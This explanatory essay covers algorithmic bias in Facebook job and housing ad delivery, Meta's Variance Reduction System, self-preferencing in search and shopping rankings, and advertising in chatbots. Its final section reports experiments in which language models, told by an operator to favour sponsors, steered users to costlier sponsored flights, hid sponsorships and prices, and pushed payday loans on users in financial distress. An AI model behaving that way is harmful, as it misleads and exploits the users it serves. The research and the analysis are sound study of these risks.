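The almost invisible pictures reached the same mix of men and women as the visible originals. Since viewers could not tell the white squares apart, Facebook must have steered the ads by analyzing the image files automatically. The software may still have learned its associations from people's reactions to earlier ads. The skew was larger among all US users, probably because the system had more auctions to choose from and could find more of the people it rated as a good match.

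### Job and housing ads

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, from doctor to lumberjack, with links to real vacancies. Each job had five versions of its ad, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman or nobody. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then use Facebook's regional figures to estimate how many people of each race had seen an ad. About a tenth of the ads appeared outside the chosen regions, and the researchers couldn't assign those viewers to a race.

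In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. The combined audience for the five janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Other advertisers' bids alone can't explain these differences. The job ads all competed for the same people at the same time, and so against the same advertisers. If Facebook had ignored their content, the ads would have reached similar audiences, though not necessarily balanced ones.

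The housing ads offered cheap or luxury properties for sale or rent. The estimated share of white viewers ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The researchers ran each ad twice, swapping which regions supplied the Black voters and which the white ones, so that differences in local demand would not look like racial differences.

The absolute figures for race are hard to interpret. The researchers uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but even a comparison ad that just linked to Google reached an audience that was about 72% Black. More of the Black voters may have had Facebook accounts, or they may have used Facebook at different times. The evidence of a disparity is therefore the difference between ads with the same target audience. The results also don't show Facebook steering Black users towards the cheapest housing, since the luxury rental ads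 had the largest share of Black viewers. Ali and colleagues stress that their results apply to their own ads and can't establish how Facebook delivers job or housing ads in general.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

One objection to the job results is that fewer women than men may be qualified for lumber work, and choosing an ad's audience by qualification is easier to justify than choosing it by sex. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised delivery work for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and Instacart, whose workforce included more women.

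Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad. Both jobs involve driving to customers' homes, so a difference in qualifications can't readily explain the gap. The researchers ran the same kind of test on LinkedIn and found no such skew, which suggests that a platform can sell job ads without it. In a later audit, the same team found racial bias in how Meta delivered ads for universities.

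### From banning targeting options to changing delivery

Legal action against Facebook first concerned how advertisers targeted their ads. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. US federal law prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting such ads by age, sex or postcode.

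Those limits don't address delivery, and Ali and colleagues argued that they could make delivery matter more. An advertiser that can't narrow its audience leaves more of the selection to the platform. Facebook also replaced its "lookalike" tool, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, with Special Ad Audiences. Imana and colleagues describe a later audit that found the new tool still produced biased audiences.

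In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first case under that law to challenge algorithmic bias. The complaint covered Meta's ad targeting options, lookalike tool and ad delivery. It alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement*. The disparate treatment claim was that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them, and the disparate impact claim was that the algorithms affected groups differently.

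Meta and the U.S. government settled on the day the government sued. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case. It also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a system to make delivery more even. Meta denied all wrongdoing in the Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), and the court made no finding of liability, so the case did not decide whether the old delivery method was illegal.

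It also left open a question about Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Facebook had argued in earlier litigation that advertisers alone decide where and when their ads appear. Ali and colleagues call this misleading, because Facebook's own choices determined who saw their ads. Courts consider whether a website materially contributed to the illegal conduct, and an auction that turns a neutral audience into a skewed one could plausibly count as such a contribution.

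### The Variance Reduction System

Meta named its new system the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. It compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's target and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The eligible ratio *E* for a group *g* is the group's share of all ad views in that audience over those 30 days. The delivery ratio *D* is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. Meta then calculates:

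$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

Here, "variance" means the smallest share of an ad's views that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratio. This differs from the term's usual statistical meaning. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but an ad gets 60% of its views from women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

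Meta calculates variance separately for sex and race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It uses four groups for race: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

The government and Meta agreed on what share of housing ads must stay within each limit. Imana and colleagues list the targets:

| Maximum variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
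|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

A 10% variance limit can allow an ad to exclude a small group completely. If a group accounts for 10% of eligible views but gets none of the ad's actual views, and the missing views go to the other groups, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The ad would meet the 10% limit but fail the 5% one.

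While an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures its variance and changes the bids. It multiplies each bid by a number *m*, so that an ad with bid *b*, estimated action rate *p* and quality score *q* has the total value

$$V = m\,b\,p + q$$

A machine-learning model raises or lowers bids based on the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer. It learns which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. The model doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race, but such a summary can contain proxies for them, and the method could hardly work without those proxies.

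In case 1 of the invented auction, raising *m* to 1.6 for women gives the ad a value of 0.16, enough to beat the rival's 0.15. Lowering *m* to 0.7 for men instead gives it a value of 0.14, and then nobody sees it. Either adjustment removes the difference between men and women, but only the first shows the vacancy to more people.

The settlement also required an outside reviewer, paid by Meta, to check the company's figures every four months. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, reported that it assessed Meta's sampling, race estimates and variance calculation. Imana and colleagues object that the firm relied on summary data from Meta, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

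### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying their own ads. They ran two copies of each ad and declared only one as a housing ad, which they inferred would switch VRS on. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead of housing, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would break Meta's rules.

Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Repeating each comparison with three audiences produced 36 pairs, half measuring race and half measuring sex.

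The system made delivery more even. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Delivery by sex needed less correction, because 15 of the 18 undeclared ads already had a variance below 5%.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it for these figures by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that had VRS switched on. Those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The test is good evidence that VRS brings the audiences of very different ads closer together, but it can't show that those audiences end up at the right proportions.

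VRS made delivery more even, but on average, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six comparisons using the hair-product ad, which Facebook would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad. Researchers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences to stop them competing with each other. Some of the difference could therefore come from rival bids, but the researchers repeated each comparison to reduce this risk.

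Meta also applied VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair-product ad's audience without VRS, 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. This was only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that the version without legal targets was much weaker.

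### What the targets miss

Imana and colleagues found three gaps in the settlement's terms. The first is that the targets are based on the number of views instead of the number of people. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by sex, even though 100 times as many men saw it.

Meta's targets also count every ad above the minimum number of views equally, so Meta could meet them with small ads and leave the largest ones skewed. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all views.

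The researchers don't show that Meta did this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* stated that the system would operate on all housing ads. But no one could tell from the compliance figures whether it worked less well on the largest ads. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers.

The terms also allow levelling down, because they set no minimum number of people an ad must reach. Barring VRS from reducing an ad's total views would remove the easiest way to meet the targets at users' expense. Meta could also share the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

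### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used VRS.

In the great majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person. Delivery can therefore be made fairer without the higher costs of VRS. Giving each group a quarter of the money is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a changing multiplier that Meta doesn't disclose.

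Equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure, though. If women cost more to reach, as in case 2, the same money buys fewer views by women. Most advertisers also don't know the race of the people they target, and letting them choose audiences by race would bring back the practice that ProPublica exposed. So Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS. The number of separate campaigns would also grow quickly with many overlapping traits.

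Ali and colleagues had earlier suggested more drastic changes. A platform could switch off prediction for some ads and show them to a random sample of the target audience. It could also move job and housing ads out of the feed and into a listing service that users search on their own. The listing service would give people more control over what they see, but it would reach only those already looking for a job or home.

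### After court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice and Meta confirmed in a joint letter to the judge that the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. Until then, Meta had to meet its duties under the agreement, and in return the government promised not to sue it over the same allegations. Both the duties and the promise have lapsed unless the parties extended the agreement. They had not asked for an extension by November 2025, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated its copy of the court record, which shows no filing after January 2023.

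In June 2026, Meta's developer instructions still required housing, job and financial ads to include all genders and, in general, all ages from 18 up. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page for such ads was still online on 5 September. This is evidence that Meta kept the special categories past the settlement's planned end date, but it doesn't show that Meta still adjusts the bids.

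Researchers could repeat the paired test to check whether the system still works. Running the hair-product ad on three audiences, with and without the housing label, would cost $120. If the two versions reached equally skewed audiences, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

### The Dutch and French findings

The settlement dealt with American housing law, so it gave no protection to job seekers in Europe. Campaigners there have relied on laws against indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. They do not have to prove that the company intended to discriminate.

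In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The complaint came from the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness, which had run test ads without choosing an audience by sex. Facebook showed ads for stereotypically female jobs mainly to women and stereotypically male jobs mainly to men.

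France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, again after a complaint based on Global Witness's tests. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of job ads non-discriminatory. Meta told reporters that it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

Neither finding is legally binding, and neither body can fine Meta or order it to change the auction. A court could do more, and judges can take such findings into account. The findings still matter because they treat ad delivery as Meta's own conduct. Otherwise, when an employer chose a neutral audience, a job seeker would have nobody to complain about, because the employer would have done nothing visibly wrong.

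### Do the ads just follow people's interests?

Platforms can defend unequal delivery by arguing that it reflects what users want. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad, even without targeting by sex, age or postcode. For many products this is harmless and even useful. In Ali and colleagues' tests, the audience for a country album ad was 80% white, while the audience for a hip-hop album ad was 13% white. If musical tastes differ in this way, each ad reached more people who would enjoy the music, and the advertiser wasted less money.

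The defence doesn't cover the effect of price. In case 2, women are just as interested as men but don't see the ad because a rival pays more to reach them. Lambrecht and Tucker's ads reached fewer women than men, even though women clicked more often.

An auction can exaggerate a real difference in interests. Suppose men are twice as likely as women to click on a job ad, so that its value is 0.20 for men and 0.10 for women. If the best rival ad's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25, the job ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions for each sex, men see the ad three times as often as women, although they are only twice as likely to click. If every rival ad's value were 0.15, no women would see the job ad, including those who wanted the job.

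Click rates among the people who saw an ad don't fully show how interested everyone else was. If Facebook shows a bodybuilding ad only to the few women it predicts will like it, those women may click as often as the men do. This weakens one of Ali and colleagues' arguments, which relied on similar click rates before and after the pictures changed. The Domino's and Instacart comparison is stronger evidence against the defence because the two jobs were similar. But men and women might still prefer different employers, so the comparison rules out a difference in qualifications more convincingly than a difference in taste.

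Another version of the defence is that advertisers have always chosen their audiences, by placing an ad in one magazine instead of another. The issue arose in *Liapes v. Facebook*, where a user complained that the ads she received depended on traits such as her age. In 2023 a California appeals court allowed her claim to go ahead. Techdirt's *An Appeals Court Broke Media Advertising* (2023) called the decision terrible, and the Copia Institute, a think tank linked to the site, asked the state's Supreme Court to correct it.

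Ali and colleagues describe three differences between Facebook and traditional media. A newspaper advertiser can buy space that reaches a broad readership, but Facebook may show an ad to a narrow audience even when the advertiser chose a broad one. A woman can pick up a magazine aimed at men and read its job ads, but she can't easily find out which ads Facebook has withheld from her. Journalists and researchers can inspect a newspaper's ads, but they can seldom see how Facebook delivered a real employer's job ad.

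Predicted clicks are also a poor measure of what matters in a job ad. Someone may click on a vacancy out of curiosity, while a well-qualified person who has never considered the work may need to see it several times before applying. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other products. That would help in case 1, where the prediction excludes women, but in case 2 women would still miss the vacancy unless the platform also stopped selling the ad slots to the highest bidder.

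## Self-preference and paid placement in search, shopping and chatbots

Platforms also make money from lists that they don't present as advertising. People who use a search engine, online shop or chatbot expect the best match first, so putting a more profitable item there distorts the list. One cause is self-preferencing, where a platform ranks its own products or services above rivals' for reasons other than merit. Another is paid placement, where an outside company pays for a better position, which distorts the list if users can't tell which positions were paid for.

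### How revenue enters a ranking

Suppose a shop gives each product a relevance *r* from 0 to 1, for how well it matches the search, and a margin *m*, for the money the shop makes if the customer buys it. The shop then sorts products by

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda m$$

The weight λ is how much relevance the shop will give up for one more unit of margin. For example, a customer searches for a kettle. Kettle A, from an independent maker, has a relevance of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1. Kettle B, the shop's own brand, has a relevance of 0.7 and a margin of 0.5.

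| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.700 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.950 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | B |

The worse match wins once λ exceeds the gap in relevance divided by the gap in margin:

$$\lambda > \frac{0.9-0.7}{0.5-0.1} = 0.5$$

If B's relevance were 0.88, any λ above 0.05 would rank it first. A small λ therefore changes the order only when two products match almost equally well, which is when outsiders have the most trouble showing which one should rank first. If the more profitable product is also the better match, λ doesn't affect the order.

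### What keeps the weight small

A shop that cares about future sales has a reason to limit λ. If margins (*m*) are measured in dollars and a satisfied customer's future business is worth *V* dollars per unit of relevance (*r*), the shop earns the most by showing the product with the highest *m* + *Vr*. Dividing by *V* gives *r* + *m*/*V* and doesn't change the order, so the most profitable λ is 1/*V*. If *V* is $4, λ is 0.25 and kettle A comes first. If *V* is $1, λ is 1 and kettle B comes first.

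Competition raises *V* because a disappointed customer can go elsewhere. Concern for reputation also raises *V*, but only if customers notice the problem. Someone who buys a kettle can tell if it leaks, but will rarely find out that a better one was on the third page of results.

The chance of being caught and penalized adds a direct cost to showing B. When *V* is $1, showing B is worth $1.20 to the shop and showing A is worth $1.00, so an expected penalty above 20 cents would make A the better choice. If the authorities catch one in a thousand showings of B, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $200.

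Disclosure lets customers discount a result that somebody paid for, but only if they understand the label. In Consumer Reports' *False Oracles*, an early study of how people search, most participants understood little about how search engines find or rank pages.

### Early arguments about search engines

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were doctoral students at Stanford in 1998 when they presented a prototype search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

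Brin and Page noted that one of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search company selling phone ads would find hard to justify to its advertisers. They also cited OpenText, a search engine that had reportedly sold the top positions for some searches, causing an uproar that helped to ruin its business. They expected the market to tolerate subtler bias. A search company could add a small factor to the scores of friendly companies and subtract one from competitors' scores, which would be very hard to detect. This is the formula above with a fixed bonus in place of λ*m*.

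In Brin and Page's last example, a major search engine failed to return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad for that search. The better an engine's ordinary results, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, so an engine that sells ads can profit from poor results even if it gives no site a ranking bonus and keeps ads strictly separate from results. Brin and Page wanted a transparent, competitive search engine in the academic world, but they turned Google into a company the same year.

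In *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engine bias was a political issue as well as a technical one. Search engines systematically gave prominence to some kinds of site and excluded others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would correct this, and called for public oversight and for search engines to disclose how they rank pages.

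Granka (2010), a researcher at Google and Stanford, replied in *The Politics of Search* that the general principles of ranking were already public and that companies kept only the specific weights secret. She argued that publishing the weights would help spammers far more than ordinary users, and that people would have fewer distinct engines to choose from if rivals copied one another's formulas. She also noted that engines apply the same rules to every search, whereas news editors decide case by case.

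Granka's point about spam is a good argument against publishing every weight, but a much weaker one against disclosing whether the engine's own profits affect the ranking, because a spammer can do little with that fact. A rule that applies to every search can still favour the same company every time. Edelman (2011), in *Bias in Search Results?*, concluded that regulation was justified because search engines sent so many users to other sites and so few companies controlled the market.

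### Google Shopping

The European Commission's case against Google concerned comparison shopping services, which list different shops' prices for a product. In 13 European countries, Google placed results from its own service prominently on its general search pages, according to SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024). Rival services appeared as ordinary links that Google's algorithms could demote. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average.

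In the Commission's evidence, moving the first search result to third place cut its clicks by about half, although the page itself had not changed. This helps to separate the effect of placement from the possibility that Google's service might have attracted more clicks simply because people preferred it.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for abusing its dominant position. Google lost its final appeal on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the Court does not treat self-preferencing as unfair competition "as a general rule", but found that Google's conduct was discriminatory and fell outside competition on the merits.

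Google told Euronews (2024) that the judgment depended on a very specific set of facts, and that changes it made in 2017 had since generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. Those changes let rival services bid against Google's own for places in the shopping box. An auction can stop Google from reserving the best positions for itself, but it replaces self-preference with paid placement, because bids partly determine who gets those positions.

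### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside products from other companies. In 2021 the news outlet The Markup examined 3,492 popular searches on Amazon's American site. It could correctly predict whether a product came first about seven times out of ten just by knowing whether the product was an Amazon brand or exclusive to the site. Amazon replied that it did not favour its store brands in search results, and that some of the positions were "merchandising placements" rather than search results.

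The economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay (2023) collected rankings from shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded the products Amazon showed them. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable characteristics, and the advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products received.

This evidence has an innocent explanation. Amazon knows how often people buy a product after seeing it and how often they return it, but outside researchers don't. If Amazon's own brands sell unusually well for their price and ratings, a ranking with λ = 0 would also put them higher.

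Unmeasured quality is a harder explanation to support for the results of Joel Waldfogel's 2024 study, which followed Amazon's rankings over time. Amazon's brands ranked 24 positions better on average than comparable products. After the EU named Amazon as a company subject to new rules on self-preferencing in September 2023, the advantage fell from about 30 positions to 20, while other major brands' positions did not change. The announcement could not have made Amazon's products worse overnight, so the drop is good evidence that some of the earlier advantage came from Amazon's choices, though the set of own-brand products on sale may also have changed. The remaining advantage could reflect self-preference, unmeasured quality or both.

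### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Under the Act, the European Commission has to show only that a gatekeeper broke the rule, whereas in the Google Shopping case it had to prove that Google dominated the market and had abused its position.

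On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search favours Google's own services in its rankings, including those for comparing products and for finding flights, trains and places to stay (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The fines on Google announced that day totalled €890 million, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The earlier shopping case had already addressed product comparison, but the new decision also covers travel. In March 2024, the Commission had also begun gathering information on whether Amazon favoured its own brands.

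The Act limits only one way that revenue can influence a ranking. A gatekeeper that stops favouring its own kettles can still sell the top position to another manufacturer, which EU consumer law allows if the gatekeeper clearly discloses the payment.

### Chatbots that carry ads

A chatbot may recommend a single product and explain why it suits the user, which makes commercial bias harder to notice than on a search page, where a user who distrusts the first result can try the second. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. A chatbot that is only as persuasive as a salesperson could still matter, because it can talk to millions of customers at once.

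Companies have taken different approaches to advertising. The table draws on *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) and *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

| Service | Advertising | Use of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Since early 2026; users can avoid ads by buying a Plus or Pro plan | Matches ads to the conversation |
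| AI Overviews (Google) | On desktop since May 2025, in eleven more countries by December 2025 | Chooses ads using the search and the generated answer |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Has its own ad formats | Uses the conversation to make ads more relevant |
| Meta AI | Helps to target ads across Meta's apps | Uses people's interactions with its AI features |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None as of early 2026 | No ads to target |

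When the ads launched, users of ChatGPT's free version could also avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI reported that its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Ji and colleagues. This is a promise to keep the formula's λ at 0 in the answer and earn ad revenue from a separate slot. Keeping λ at 0 removes the direct distortion, but as in the airline example, a company that sells ads beside its answers may still gain from a less complete answer, because the user then has more reason to click an ad.

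Companies also have a reason to blur the boundary between ads and answers. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for was labelled as an ad. US regulators treat an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent. In April 2025, Xu, Chen and colleagues surveyed 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), and 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable, while 4.2% called them acceptable.

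### Testing models with a conflict of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a company's interest conflicts with the user's. They had 23 models act as booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested but did not require prioritising airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for particular brands could not explain the results.

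Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages implied they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This gap widened when models reasoned before answering, mainly because they recommended the flight more often to users who seemed well off.

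In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of these conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them. The models showed bias in what they emphasised and left out, though Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times. When the models mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Grok nearly always described the sponsored flight more favourably, while Claude almost never did.

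The researchers also tested whether models would promote a harmful product to a user in serious financial trouble who asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models whose results the paper reports recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%. Its results show that a model can take account of a sponsor's instructions and still refuse a harmful promotion.

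To measure how the models balanced the two interests, Wu and colleagues modelled each model's preference as

$$U = \beta\, U_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, U_{\text{company}}$$

The ratio γ/β plays the same role as λ. Most models responded to the user's interests, measured by the price relative to the user's wealth, but their response to the size of the commission was much less consistent.

Maier and colleagues repeated this part with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by no more than 5 percentage points at any level of wealth. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by about 80 points. The model behaved more as if each sponsor had a fixed bonus, which it dropped when the user clearly couldn't afford the flight, so it was not trading relevance against profit.

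In all of these experiments, the researchers instructed models to favour sponsors, and none of them studied a working ad system. If OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, as it says, the model that writes the answer may never receive such an instruction. The results show what could happen if an operator did give one. Ordinary quality tests might not reveal the instruction, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to serve ads lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

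### How users can resist the sponsor

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on ten open models and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the only two that had also been in the original study. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. They then tried adding one of four short instructions to the user's message:

| User's added instruction | Open models | OpenAI models |
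|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last instruction almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, but it also specified which flight to choose. When quality matters as much as price, the cheapest product may be a poor match. The instruction to ignore sponsorship is better evidence that users can undo the bias, because it works nearly as well without specifying what to pick. However, users would only think to write it if they already suspected a sponsor.

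Maier and colleagues argue that users' own instructions protect them better than the operator's do. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced them to zero. The comparison is uneven because only the user's instruction made price the criterion. Operators' instructions can also backfire. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when told to consider only the customer's interests.

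The payday loan results were worse than those for flights. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither user instructions nor price comparison would protect people from harmful products, leaving safety training as the only defence. Their reasoning is plausible, because someone in financial distress is unlikely to ask for a neutral table. But they tested the added instructions only on flights, so it is unknown whether they would help a borrower.

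The loan figures may also be too high. Software counted an answer as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also count a warning against such loans. The researchers checked 30 random answers and estimated an error below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to rule out an error of several percent.

The share of answers found to recommend the sponsored flight also depends on which AI judge classifies them. Three judges classified the same 1,000 answers from the open models and counted 47%, 65% and 71% as recommending it. When a table was requested, the share fell to between 1% and 2% with all three judges.

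### When ads pay for access

Running a chatbot costs money for every answer, and many people can't or won't pay for a subscription. Ji and colleagues built a model of a monopoly that can charge for its service, show ads or do both. Each person has a value θ between 0 and 1 for better answers. If the company improves a cheap plan, some premium subscribers will want to switch to it, so the company has to lower its premium price to keep them. Subtracting this loss from a person's own valuation gives the "virtual value" of serving that person:

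$$v(\theta) = \theta - \frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}$$

Here *F* is the share of people with a valuation below θ, and *f* is the density of people at θ. If valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula simplifies to 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5. A company that relied only on subscriptions would give that half no useful service. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of them.

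In this model, ads can widen access but leave other users worse off. Plans that combine a fee with some ads become worse than they would be without advertising. Premium subscribers then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising sometimes benefits consumers more than either a ban or no limit. The limit makes cheap plans more useful while preserving some of the revenue that pays for them. This finding depends on the assumption that better answers make ads more valuable, which they support with suggestive evidence but have not measured directly. US Senator Edward Markey has proposed a narrower restriction, a ban on chatbot advertising to minors.

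Zhang and colleagues ask when a company's own interest would lead it to leave ads out. In their model, it shows an ad with an answer only if

$$P R > \delta\,(V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{ad}})$$

*P* is the chance that the user engages with an answer containing an ad, and *R* is the revenue if that happens. The right-hand side is the future income lost by showing the ad. In it, δ discounts later income, and the two *V*s are the user's expected future value to the company after an ad-free answer and after one with an ad. If *P* is 0.8 and *R* is 5 cents, the ad earns 4 cents on average. The company shows it if the expected future loss is 3 cents, but not if it is 6.

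Competition makes ad-free answers more attractive to the company, because annoyed users can leave for a rival. In simulations, heavy advertising earned more at first but lost users and subscribers later, and switching to ad-free answers afterwards did not fully repair the damage. The simulations assume that ads drive users away. That is reasonable for ads that people notice, but hidden sponsored recommendations might not annoy anyone, which would give the company less reason to limit them.

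An auction can also limit how far revenue distorts an answer. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) sets a minimum bid for each ad, equal to the value of the ad-free content divided by the ad's relevance. If the ad-free content has a value of 0.6, the minimum bid is 2 for an ad with a relevance of 0.3 and 6 for one with a relevance of 0.1. This excludes poorly matched ads with low bids, but a rich advertiser can still place one by bidding enough. The winning ad also influences the model's text, which makes the advertising harder to label.

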